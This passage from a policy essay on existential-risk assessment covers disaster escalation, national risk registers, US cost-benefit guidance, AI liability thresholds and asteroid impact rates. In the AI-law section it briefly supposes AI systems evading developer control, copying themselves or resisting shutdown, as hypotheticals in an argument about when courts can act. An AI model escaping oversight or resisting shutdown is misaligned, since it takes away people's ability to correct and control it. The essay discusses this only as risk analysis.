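If conditions stay the same throughout a disaster, the probability that all three layers fail is

(0.9 × 0.05³) + (0.1 × 0.55³) ≈ 0.017.

This is about one in sixty, or 17 times the figure for independent failures. More than 99% of it comes from the periods of conflict.

If a government made response work perfectly in ordinary conditions but didn't improve it during conflict, response's overall failure rate would fall from 10% to 5.5%, but the risk of extinction would fall by less than 1%. Halving the time that the major powers spend in conflict would roughly halve that risk.

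Small emergencies mostly test the defences in ordinary conditions, so a good record with them may be weak evidence of how the defences would perform in the conditions that matter most. Hanson similarly doubts that past performance is much use for checking engineers' claims that a dike will fail only once a century, or police claims that they could keep order during a social collapse.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss several interactions between the layers of defence but do not model them. They use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken defences against many dangers. A regional war can be a risk factor even if it never spreads, because it makes governments less able to cooperate. Their example of a compound disaster is the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so congested that planes had to taxi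 on the runway used for take-off, and two collided there. One defence can also interfere with another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow both the spread of the disease and research on a treatment.

### Dividing the budget

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significant amounts on all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out. For example, if the first halving of each layer's failure rate costs $1 billion and the second costs $2 billion, $3 billion could buy two halvings in one layer, cutting the risk to a quarter, or one halving in each layer, cutting it to an eighth.

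With only $1 billion, there would be nothing to split. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this and say that spreading the money tends to be best only when the total is fairly large. A government should also skip any layer it has little hope of improving, such as response to a large asteroid.

This advice is for minimising the risk of extinction, but a government that counts only people now alive would divide the money differently. Suppose a catastrophe kills 1 million people if response contains it, 1 billion if it becomes global, and all 8 billion if resilience fails too. If each layer fails one time in ten, halving the failure rate of either prevention or response saves about 8.5 million lives in expectation. Halving the failure rate of resilience saves 3.5 million, and even that figure assumes that 7 billion people survive the global catastrophe if resilience holds. The escalation argument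 therefore gives such a government a strong reason to fund prevention and response, but a weaker one to fund resilience.

### The UN's ten escalating hazards

Whether an event grows depends on both its force and what it strikes. Disaster researchers define a hazard as a process or activity that may cause harm, exposure as the presence of people and property in its path, and vulnerability as whatever makes them easily harmed. An earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard, but nobody is exposed to it. In a city where every building can withstand the shaking, many people are exposed but few are vulnerable.

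Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, used these terms in a study for the United Nations disaster risk office and its partners. They began with a catalogue of 302 hazards that the office and the International Science Council had compiled. They reviewed the literature, held two online consultations and surveyed experts about which hazards could escalate into global or existential catastrophes, using 254 of the responses. For each hazard with at least five responses, they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could, compared with 38 of 77 for flash floods.

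The table gives the ten hazards with the most agreement, and how each might grow or make another disaster worse.

| Hazard | Possible route to a larger disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Particles block sunlight and reduce harvests |
| Deadly pandemics | Infection spreads and overwhelms health care |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Outbreaks become harder to treat |
| Harmful algal blooms | Toxins and lack of oxygen damage fisheries and food supplies |
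| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Smoke and soot block sunlight and cause famine |
| Radiation agents | Fallout or accidents contaminate large areas |
| Infrastructure disruption | Failures in power or communications stop other services |
| Internet-connected devices | Cyberattacks disrupt health care, banking or energy |
| International armed conflict | More states join in, or the war turns nuclear |
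| Environmental degradation from conflict | Damage to land and resources causes further instability |

Some of the routes by which a hazard could escalate are much more convincing than others, and agreement that escalation is possible does not show how likely it is. For nuclear winter, Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 5 billion people could starve. For algal blooms, they describe poisoned seafood, dead fish and economic losses, which fall far short of their threshold of 10% of humanity. Antimicrobial resistance was associated with 4.95 million deaths in 2019, but it seems more likely to worsen a pandemic than to cause a global catastrophe alone. Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue omitted climate change and artificial intelligence, which Stauffer and colleagues treat as processes that can worsen many other hazards.

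They also looked for features these hazards share, so that governments could recognise new ones. Escalating hazards tend to spread by themselves, reach across the world, cause failures in several systems at once, change societies irreversibly, overwhelm emergency services and erode trust. They are hard to predict and require several governments to act together. Many come from technology, and many are new or result from recent development.

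These ten features are of limited use as a warning system. Stauffer and colleagues derived them from hazards that experts had already judged able to escalate, without checking how often other hazards share them. A flash flood, for example, can also overwhelm emergency services. Global reach and irreversible change mostly describe a disaster that has already escalated, so they come too late to be a warning.

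An emergency's ability to spread by itself is a useful warning sign because officials can observe it early. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–16, the World Health Organization and the affected countries were slow to recognise what was happening, and more than 11,000 people died. Stauffer and colleagues suggest looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or stop a disaster's growth. Isolating early patients does this in an epidemic by reducing the number of people each one infects. The Ebola outbreak never became global, so it is evidence of how responses fail, but not of how often such failures lead to global catastrophe.

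### Slow and indirect routes

A hazard might not need to be large at all. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on spectacular events that could end humanity directly. They write

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Nobody has units for these quantities, so the equation can't produce a number. It expresses the idea that a minor shock could grow into a global emergency if people are vulnerable and exposed enough. Liu and colleagues mention vulnerabilities such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops, electricity grids that share weaknesses, and distrust of authorities that undermines disaster relief. People create some vulnerabilities on purpose. A country that keeps missiles ready to launch on warning strengthens its deterrent, but makes it more likely that a faulty warning will start a war.

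Hanson explains how a society could lose far more than the initial shock destroys. A modern economy needs electricity, water, transport and many other systems at once, so a long failure in one can stop the others. Cooperation can also break down. People usually behave honestly partly because they expect to deal with each other again, and in a severe crisis those future dealings matter less to them. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe might take one to stay alive. Others then expect thieves to go unpunished, and stop investing in anything that thieves might take. Hanson notes that a century of reduced rain, including three droughts, apparently drove the Maya from their cities, even though they had great experience with irrigation and drought.

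The Maya collapse did not spread to the rest of the world, but Liu and colleagues argue that societies which once failed separately have since merged into one, so a collapse could now affect them all. That makes a global collapse easier to imagine, but they don't estimate its probability. Extinction would also require the survivors to die out everywhere, perhaps over centuries. Their argument is a good reason to study vulnerabilities, though it doesn't show how much a government should spend on them.

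Sundaram and Mani discuss a 2025 systemic risk framework that tries to describe these processes more precisely. It treats the world's economies, technologies and institutions as one connected system. Hazards can come from outside the system, as asteroids do, or from within it, as nuclear weapons do, and the system's vulnerabilities can then amplify the harm. The framework also includes latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would return quickly and add to the war's harm, even if the spraying had been safe for decades.

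A moderate volcanic eruption could do damage worldwide if it happened near shipping lanes, undersea cables or other critical systems. Sundaram and Mani report earlier work by Mani and colleagues on these places, which they call "pinch points". Nobody can prevent the eruption, but governments and companies could build duplicate cables or plan other shipping routes. Such an eruption could disrupt the economy without causing mass death. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, it cost billions of dollars in lost trade before traffic resumed. To become a global catastrophe, an eruption would have to cut off food or other essentials from hundreds of millions of people for a long time.

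### When preparing for small events makes large ones worse

A government that prepares well for small emergencies may increase the danger from large ones, as in Hanson's example of staying put in a burning tower. Hanson worries that political systems may reward officials for preparing for the most common situations, even when rare ones account for most of the expected damage.

Nuclear weapons, Hanson's other example, are a harder case. Suppose they reduce expected deaths from conventional wars from 50,000 a year to 10,000, but create a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion people. They would prevent 40,000 deaths a year but cause an expected 100,000. The world would still have a 99.6% chance of getting through forty years without a nuclear war, and the policy would seem to be working all that time. Better safeguards could reduce the danger but probably not remove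 it. Liu and colleagues cite the theorist Kenneth Boulding's remark that weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody.

Trade may involve a similar conflict. A country whose harvest fails can buy food abroad, which makes local famines less likely. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that growing specialisation and interdependence may weaken humanity's resilience. If harvests failed in several exporting countries at once, importers might find nobody willing to sell.

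A measure can also replace one extreme risk with another. Liu and colleagues give the example of advanced AI surveillance, which could help catch people engineering a pandemic but also help a totalitarian regime find and repress its opponents.

These conflicts are a reason to examine each measure separately, but they don't refute the escalation argument. Hanson accepts that for wars and plagues, preventing small events may be the best way to prevent large ones. Isolating the first patients in an outbreak helps whether the disease would otherwise have killed a hundred people or a hundred million. Stauffer and colleagues, as well as Sundaram and Mani, also argue that preparing for extreme disasters makes societies better at coping with smaller ones. That seems plausible for disease surveillance or stronger food systems, but bridging usually depends on the reverse claim, that preparing for smaller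 disasters helps with extreme ones.

An official can check for a conflict by estimating what a measure does to events of several sizes, as in the nuclear example, not just the typical one. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, the official can still ask what a plan depends on. A hospital that borrows staff from neighbouring regions can cope with a local epidemic but not a national one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Emergency exercises can find such weaknesses if the organisers keep enlarging the imaginary disaster until the plan fails.

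Sometimes small and large events need different actions, and the plan has to include a rule for switching between them. A tower's managers could tell people to stay put unless the fire spreads to another floor, and give one person the authority to order everybody out. This works only if that person learns in time that the fire has spread.

The usual earthquake advice is to shelter under a desk or doorway, which protects people from falling objects. Hanson reports a claim that when a whole building collapses, people are safer pressed against something that won't compress, such as a cabinet full of paper. People may not be able to switch from one response to the other, because nobody can tell in the first few seconds whether the building will stand. An official would first have to find out whether the claim is true, and then choose the single piece of advice that saves the most lives across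 earthquakes of every size.

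## How governments write extreme risks into registers, analysis and law

Officials seldom plan for the extreme version of a hazard unless a risk register, a manual for economic analysis or a statute gives them a reason to. Each of these documents has its own rules about which risks count, so a danger can qualify under one but not another. The procedural claim, that existing policies and offices can deal with existential risks, depends heavily on these rules.

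### The likelihood-impact grid

The British government publishes a shortened version of its classified assessment of the dangers facing the country. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Departments score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and the two scores determine its position on a grid. Likelihood is the chance that a particular scenario happens at least once within the assessment period. That period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because those threats change faster. Impact combines seven kinds of harm, including damage to human welfare, the economy and essential services. The table shows the bands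 for likelihood, deaths and economic cost from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

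A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood in the 2026 edition, which makes it one of the most serious risks on the grid.

Each step up the deaths column is roughly a fivefold increase, but the column stops at 1,000. Sam Hilton, a researcher affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objected to this cap in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee. Hilton calculated that Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued. On the same fivefold steps, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11, and of everyone on Earth, 14.

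The cap on impact scores puts very different dangers in the same cell. A scenario that would kill 2,000 people and one that would kill all 69 million people in Britain both score 5 for impact. If each has a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, both also score 2 for likelihood, even though the expected deaths are 10 for the first and 345,000 for the second.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study national risk assessments, found a milder version of the problem when they plotted six invented risks on the grid. Three clustered near the top corner, although one of these had 20 times the expected deaths of another. Boyd and Wilson would replace the grid with a list ranked by expected harm. The list would show such differences, provided it included the extreme scenario.

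### The reasonable worst case

Before scoring a risk, officials must choose which version of it to score. British departments use a "reasonable worst-case scenario". According to official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this should be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the risk, based on evidence such as intelligence reports or historical precedent. The aim is consistency, since comparing the best case for floods with the worst case for power cuts would be useless.

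The 2026 guide describes these scenarios as the worst plausible versions of a risk after officials have excluded "highly unlikely extremes", a step that removes most existential risks. A low probability doesn't by itself keep a danger off the register, since the grid has a row for likelihoods below 0.2% that contains some nuclear accidents. But the register lists a pandemic as one scenario, in which half the population falls ill. A pandemic that ended civilisation would be a highly unlikely extreme of the same risk, so officials would exclude it before anyone estimated its likelihood or impact.

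The register also covers nuclear war in a reduced form. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes the risk that one country misreads another's intentions and launches a nuclear strike. In the 2025 edition, this scored 4 for impact, one point below a pandemic and the same as severe cold weather. The government scores mainly the effects within Britain, even for events abroad. This is sensible for an overseas earthquake but less so for a nuclear exchange, because smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests in countries that took no part.

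Hilton thinks the scenarios also confuse how bad an event could be with how much the government can reasonably prepare for. The influenza scenario, for example, reflected what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". Planners need to know that, but a finance minister comparing risks needs to know how bad each event could be. If officials shrink a scenario because they could not cope with the full version, the minister will underestimate the risks the country is least prepared for.

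Covid-19 showed the harm of choosing the wrong scenario. The register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people in Britain. Drawing on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants, Hilton reports that the health department concentrated on influenza. Its strategy mentioned isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, but not lockdowns. Academic papers available by 2017 had warned that other diseases could kill millions.

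The government has since started to consider several scenarios for some risks and to update its assessments more often, and its pandemic planning now allows for an unknown "disease X". It also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties and the loss of essential services, whatever their cause. Such preparation is the best argument for using a register against existential risks, because emergency food distribution, for example, would help after a nuclear war that no scenario had predicted. But officials still need to decide how much food to store and for how many people, and they will choose smaller numbers if their scenario is limited to plausible events.

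Other countries' registers have similar gaps. Boyd and Wilson found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks in five national assessments. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, is more favourable. It reports that Switzerland covers AI, asteroids, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and that Britain covers most of the major hazards.

The disagreement is partly about what it means to cover a hazard. Boyd and Wilson cite the researcher Kevin Kohler's comparison of how Switzerland and Britain assess volcanic risk. The Swiss put the chance of a damaging eruption at 1 in 70,000, and the British at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4, but both considered only eruptions that would affect them fairly directly. Neither mentioned the 1-in-625 chance of an eruption elsewhere on the scale of Tambora in 1815, which could devastate harvests around the world and cause a global famine. A reader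 checking only for the word "volcano" would still count both countries as covering the hazard.

### A short window on a growing risk

A danger can also drop out because it lies beyond the assessment period. Imagine a new technology that has a 0.0001% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this year. The risk grows by about 26.5% a year, so it reaches 10% a year in the fiftieth year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over n years is

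1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on. The answer depends almost entirely on where the assessment stops.

| Assessment period, starting now | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 2 years | 0.0002% |
| 5 years | 0.0008% |
| 30 years | 0.4% |
| 50 years | 39% |

A two-year assessment would rank this danger far below almost anything else a government worries about, but the chance of a catastrophe over fifty years is more than 25%.

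After 2019, Britain assessed all risks over two years instead of five. It has since returned to five years for accidents and natural hazards, which helps with some dangers but in this example raises the figure only from 0.0002% to 0.0008%. Hilton also described a cutoff that excluded scenarios less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, which would have kept the technology out of the assessment for its first ten years.

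Governments repeat their assessments, so they would eventually notice the risk. At the start of the forty-sixth year, the chance over the next five years would be about 29%, enough for the highest likelihood score. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long the precautions take. Five years may be plenty of time to stockpile masks, but it would be much too short to negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify it. The assessment period should therefore be at least as long as the slowest important precaution takes.

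Nobody can forecast the risk from a technology fifty years ahead, and the growth rate here is invented. But registers already contain very uncertain figures. Kohler found that Switzerland put the yearly chance of a particular solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. It kept the storm in its assessment and revised the number, which seems better than leaving the storm out until the number was reliable.

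Boyd and Wilson tested how much such choices matter by changing the period, the discount rate, the type of scenario and the rule for ranking their six invented risks. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. They note that the European Commission advises governments to look ahead 25 to 35 years if possible and to include any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6% of national income, which would bring every existential risk into a national assessment.

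### Artificial intelligence as a chronic risk

The UK government has a separate process for dangers that build up over many years. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 of them, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI. Officials describe how each risk might develop and interact with others, but don't score its likelihood or impact, because they consider such scores less useful for problems that are continuous and spread across society.

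The entry on AI discusses bioweapons, cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation, job losses and an international arms race. It doesn't mention human extinction or people losing control of AI systems. Departments must also explain how AI could worsen the emergencies on the main register, so an AI-assisted cyberattack can affect the score for cyberattacks.

This works for harms that AI makes more likely or more severe. A sudden disaster caused by an AI system by itself would be harder to place. The main register is meant for emergencies but has no scenario for this one. The process that does cover AI produces no probability, so a treasury official would have none to use in comparing the danger with a pandemic.

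### Putting catastrophe into Circular A-4

In the United States, Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of the rules they propose. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed adding guidance to the circular on threats that could kill tens of millions of people or more, including those that could cause extinction.

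The Circular applies only once an agency has proposed a rule, and extreme risks often drop out of consideration before then. Congress explicitly requires about a third of regulations, and most of the others are routine updates. Phillips-Robins found no public analysis of a regulation that tried to put a value on preventing pandemics, bioterrorism or hostile AI. Much of the government's work on these dangers, including funding research on pathogens and keeping nuclear weapons safe, doesn't involve regulations.

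For this reason, Phillips-Robins also wanted an executive order requiring agencies to submit yearly plans on the catastrophic and existential risks in their areas. The plans would include expert estimates of each threat's probability and size, and proposals for reducing it. Additional nonbinding principles would encourage agencies to keep registers of these risks and not to dismiss a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary cutoff.

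Some critics of cost-benefit analysis think its numbers would be meaningless for extreme risks. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King say the same about pandemics and nuclear annihilation, and think people can only tell stories about them. Many people who agree prefer the precautionary principle, which in its usual form calls for strong action against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are.

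Phillips-Robins replies that officials can't avoid judging probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a $700 million programme might prevent a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans. At $7 million per life, those lives come to $2,310 trillion. An official who rejects the programme because its benefits are too small is implicitly judging that it would lower the probability by less than

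$700 million ÷ $2,310 trillion ≈ 1 in 3.3 million.

The calculation doesn't show the true probability, and adding up individual values probably overstates what a whole country would pay. But it narrows a vague disagreement to whether the programme would reduce the risk by more than a specific threshold. Experts who can't say whether the reduction would be one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand might still agree that it would be more than one in 3.3 million.

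The precautionary principle is hard to apply when both acting and not acting are dangerous. Research on new pathogens, for example, might help stop the next pandemic or start it. Under one strict version of the principle, officials must choose the option with the least bad worst case. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem affecting millions of patients. Under the strict version, the regulator would have to reject the drug. This version would also be little use in a pandemic, because every available policy leaves some chance of disaster.

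### Why numbers need written reasons

Phillips-Robins's proposed amendment would require agencies to make a written case for a policy alongside the calculation, especially when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous harm. If agencies relied on the numbers alone, an analyst who put a high enough cost on extinction could use a probability that nobody can check to rank a speculative programme against bioweapons above a pollution rule that would almost certainly save thousands of lives.

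The idea has precedents in administrative law, which often requires officials to give reasons for their decisions. Written reasons let Congress, outside experts and the public find weak steps in an argument. In the bioweapons example, the agency would have to explain which attack it expected the research to stop, who might attempt it and why existing controls would fail.

There is also a statistical reason for distrusting very large claims. An analyst should combine the estimate for a particular programme with what is known about similar programmes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the effects of past programmes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. Someone then claims that a new programme will save X lives, and the likely error in the claim is as large as X itself. The best estimate after combining the two is

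X × 100² / (100² + X²).

In some models, once the number of lives a programme claims to save passes a certain point, a larger claim lowers the estimate of how many it will save. For example, a claim of 100 lives becomes an estimate of 50, a claim of 1,000 becomes about 10, and a claim of 1 million becomes a hundredth of a life. Phillips-Robins mentions such models as a reason why far-fetched claims need not dominate policy.

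The result depends on the bell curve, which makes enormous effects almost impossible from the start. Phillips-Robins also says that pandemics and wars follow power laws, where the largest events cause most of the deaths. If a programme's benefits come mainly from preventing the largest events, those benefits probably have a fat tail too, and a large claim should be discounted much less. An agency therefore can't dismiss a pandemic programme just because its estimated benefit is huge. It has to look at how the programme would work, which is a good reason to ask for the written case.

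Relying on written reasons can bias officials toward familiar dangers, which are easier to explain convincingly than new ones. They may accept a poor argument about terrorism and reject a better one about AI. Requiring the numbers as well makes this bias easier to notice.

### The 2023 revision and its withdrawal

The Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4 in 2023. The Institute for Law & AI, which had published Phillips-Robins's paper, commented on the draft. It asked the office to include catastrophic and existential risks, even those far in the future, in regulatory analysis and to give agencies more guidance on irreversible outcomes (LawAI, 2023).

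The final version made more general changes. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) reports that, in the section on scope, the office told agencies to continue an analysis until it captures all the important costs and benefits, and let them count effects on foreigners in some cases. The paper's summary of that section mentions no separate category for catastrophes. Elsewhere, the office asked agencies to display important effects prominently even when they could not quantify them. It also dropped the presumption of risk neutrality, under which a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion.

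These changes did not mention catastrophic risks, but they could have made a large difference to how those risks were assessed. In Shulman and Thornley's example, fewer than 4% of the lives saved were American, so counting everyone would multiply the number of lives counted by more than 25. The office also lowered the main discount rate to 2%, from the 3% and 7% used in the 2003 version. A benefit worth $1 billion in fifty years is worth about $372 million today at 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%.

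The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. The office rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, a decision that Dudley, a scholar of regulation, discusses in an epilogue to her comments on the draft. Agencies that propose a rule against a catastrophic risk therefore again follow the older guidance, which uses higher discount rates and focuses on Americans.

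The withdrawal covered regulations but not federal spending, which has its own guidance, Circular A-94. Robinson noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025) that the 2023 revision of A-94 was still in place, although it resembled the version of A-4 that the office had just rescinded. So the same pandemic precaution could look more valuable as a government programme than as a rule imposed on private laboratories.

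### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress took a more direct approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which added separate definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk to the U.S. Code. Because the law names extinction, extinction doesn't have to pass a plausibility test to be considered.

The Act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of both kinds of risk over the next thirty years. They sought help from a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. RAND (2024) examined nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, extreme climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and AI. It concluded that the overall risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the coming decade.

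Thirty years is six times the longest period in the British register. For the imaginary technology whose risk grew every year, the longer period would raise the estimate from 0.0008% to 0.4%, which is high enough for a legislator to notice. The estimate would still leave out most of the danger, which comes in the final decade. The law requires a new assessment every ten years, but the second would put the chance at only about 4.5%, and the third, twenty years from now, would be the first to cover the final decade. Ten years between assessments is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose behaviour changes very little in that time, but far too long for AI.

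The Act also requires FEMA to produce a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe, including how to provide basic necessities. Boyd and Wilson call the law world-leading and see no good reason why other countries couldn't copy it.

The law has limited practical force, however, because Congress asked for an assessment and plans but did not say how much risk was acceptable or require any agency to reduce it. The assessment has the same legal effect whether it puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in ten. To use the findings to set a budget, officials would need to estimate how much each precaution would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley had to rely on their own judgement for the same estimates.

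### Thresholds in AI law

Laws on AI need a more definite test, because companies have to know when their duties apply. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

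New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different initial threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" without setting a threshold in deaths or money. It defines this as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice commit to assessing four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and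 loss of control.

The word "catastrophic" therefore covers an enormous range.

| Where the threshold comes from | Deaths | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100, including serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No number | No number |
| British register, highest impact score | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
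| Global catastrophe, at 10% of humanity | About 800 million | None |

The last figure is about 16 million times California's. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, urged companies, officials and journalists to distinguish clearly between catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Without that distinction, a headline about a company's "catastrophic risk" report could refer to a factory explosion or to the end of humanity.

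A law with a low threshold technically covers extinction too. California's figure is a minimum, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control and killed everyone would exceed it. The duties apply even if prosecutors and regulators can't prove that extinction is possible or agree on what the future is worth. Many of the precautions are also the same for smaller and larger catastrophes. For example, testing whether a model can help make a pathogen guards against an outbreak that kills 60 people as well as one that kills billions.

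Some existential catastrophes would still fall outside the definition. The harm has to come from a single incident, so it would be hard to apply the law to a gradual loss of human control through thousands of separate decisions. A permanent dictatorship might cause no deaths and little property damage. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, so a company could argue that an unprecedented disaster is too speculative to count. The European definition is broader on all these points, but its vagueness makes it harder for a company to know what it must do.

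Even when a legal definition of catastrophic risk covers extinction, the law may give nobody a reason to treat extinction as worse than the smallest harm that qualifies. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of killing 100 people, saving one life in expectation. The second would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, saving about 8,000 lives in expectation. Both reduce "catastrophic risk" as California's SB 53 defines it, and a developer could reasonably choose the first because its benefit is easier to demonstrate. The law's penalties don't correct this, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation whether the neglected risk threatened 60 people or everyone.

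A stricter test can exclude extreme risks by demanding too much evidence too soon. For example, a law might let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The word "imminent" would create the same problem as a short assessment period, with a court deciding when the period begins. A model about to help someone release a pathogen might meet the test, but one that made a disaster somewhat more likely in each of the next ten years probably would not, even if its total risk was much larger. A court can require strong evidence of danger without requiring the danger to be close. There are good reasons for a demanding standard, because blocking a product is a severe step and a government could abuse the power. But if an AI system might copy itself or resist being shut down, the last chance for a court order to work could come well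 before the harm looks imminent.

Legislators could keep a low threshold for reporting incidents and add a separate duty to address the risk of human extinction. The U.S. Code already defines extinction separately from other global catastrophes, so they could use its wording. A developer could then use one provision to report an accident that injured 60 people and the other to explain what it had done to make extinction less likely.

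## Hazards where smaller events inform the extreme case

A law can require companies or officials to address extinction, but they still need evidence about how likely it is and which precautions would help. Smaller events can supply that evidence to the extent that five conditions hold:

- Smaller events occur, so researchers have a record to study.
- The same process produces small and extreme events, so the frequency of the small ones is evidence about the extreme ones.
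- The process is stable enough to extrapolate, so its past rate is a fair guide to the coming century.
- Society survives failures and learns from them, so people can correct a bad precaution before the extreme case arrives.
- Measures for small events also help against large ones, so money spent on ordinary emergencies lowers the extreme risk too.

Few hazards meet all five conditions. A long record of a stable process can give a good estimate of a disaster's probability even when nobody can prevent the disaster. A precaution may also work at every scale when its users can only guess at the probability.

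### Counting asteroids

Asteroids meet most of the conditions. Small ones reach Earth often enough to leave a record. One about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people. One about 10 kilometres across probably killed off the dinosaurs. Both came from the same population of objects, most of which drift inwards from the asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter.

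Craters provide a long-term record of impacts. Erosion has erased most of Earth's older craters, but the Moon has no weather and its craters last for billions of years. Scientists have dated parts of the lunar surface using rocks that astronauts brought back. Counting the craters on those parts gives the average impact rate for each crater size.

Telescopes provide a second estimate of the impact rate. Astronomers first convert an asteroid's brightness into a diameter, which requires knowing how reflective it is, because a large dark asteroid can look as faint as a small bright one. They then correct for the asteroids they missed by simulating a large population and calculating what share of it their telescopes would have detected. Finally, they multiply the corrected number by each object's chance of hitting the Earth.

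Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimated that about 20,000 near-Earth objects are more than 140 metres across. An object of roughly this size has about a 0.0021 chance of hitting the Earth in a million years, so the expected number of impacts is

20,000 × 0.0021 = 42 per million years,

or one every 24,000 years. The table gives the results of their full calculation, which lets the chance vary with size.

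| Diameter | Average time between impacts |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10 metres | About 40 years |
| More than 140 metres | 19,000–24,000 years |
| More than 1 kilometre | 570,000–660,000 years |
| More than 5 kilometres | About 33 million years |

Estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth are least certain for the smallest objects. Fireball records suggest that 10-metre objects arrive every ten years, four times as often as telescope surveys imply. Large asteroids are the easiest to see, so astronomers can count most of them. For wars, by contrast, estimates are least certain for the largest events, and analysts have to extrapolate from smaller wars to estimate their frequency.

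The process also seems stable. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, followed the orbits of 5 million simulated objects for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which implies an impact by something larger than 140 metres about every 11,000 years. With so few hits, the result is rough. One fewer would have made it 17,000 years and one more about 8,000. But an estimate from 1958 put the interval at around 22,000 years, and two recent ones put it at 25,000, although astronomers have discovered thousands of objects in between. (Other estimates that Nugent and colleagues list range from 2,000 years to 100,000, without a trend in either direction.)

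Nugent and colleagues infer that the undiscovered objects are probably much like the known ones. They make an exception for objects from other star systems, which surveys might be systematically missing. Astronomers knew of only two of these when the paper was written, and found a third in July 2025.

### From a curve to an official target

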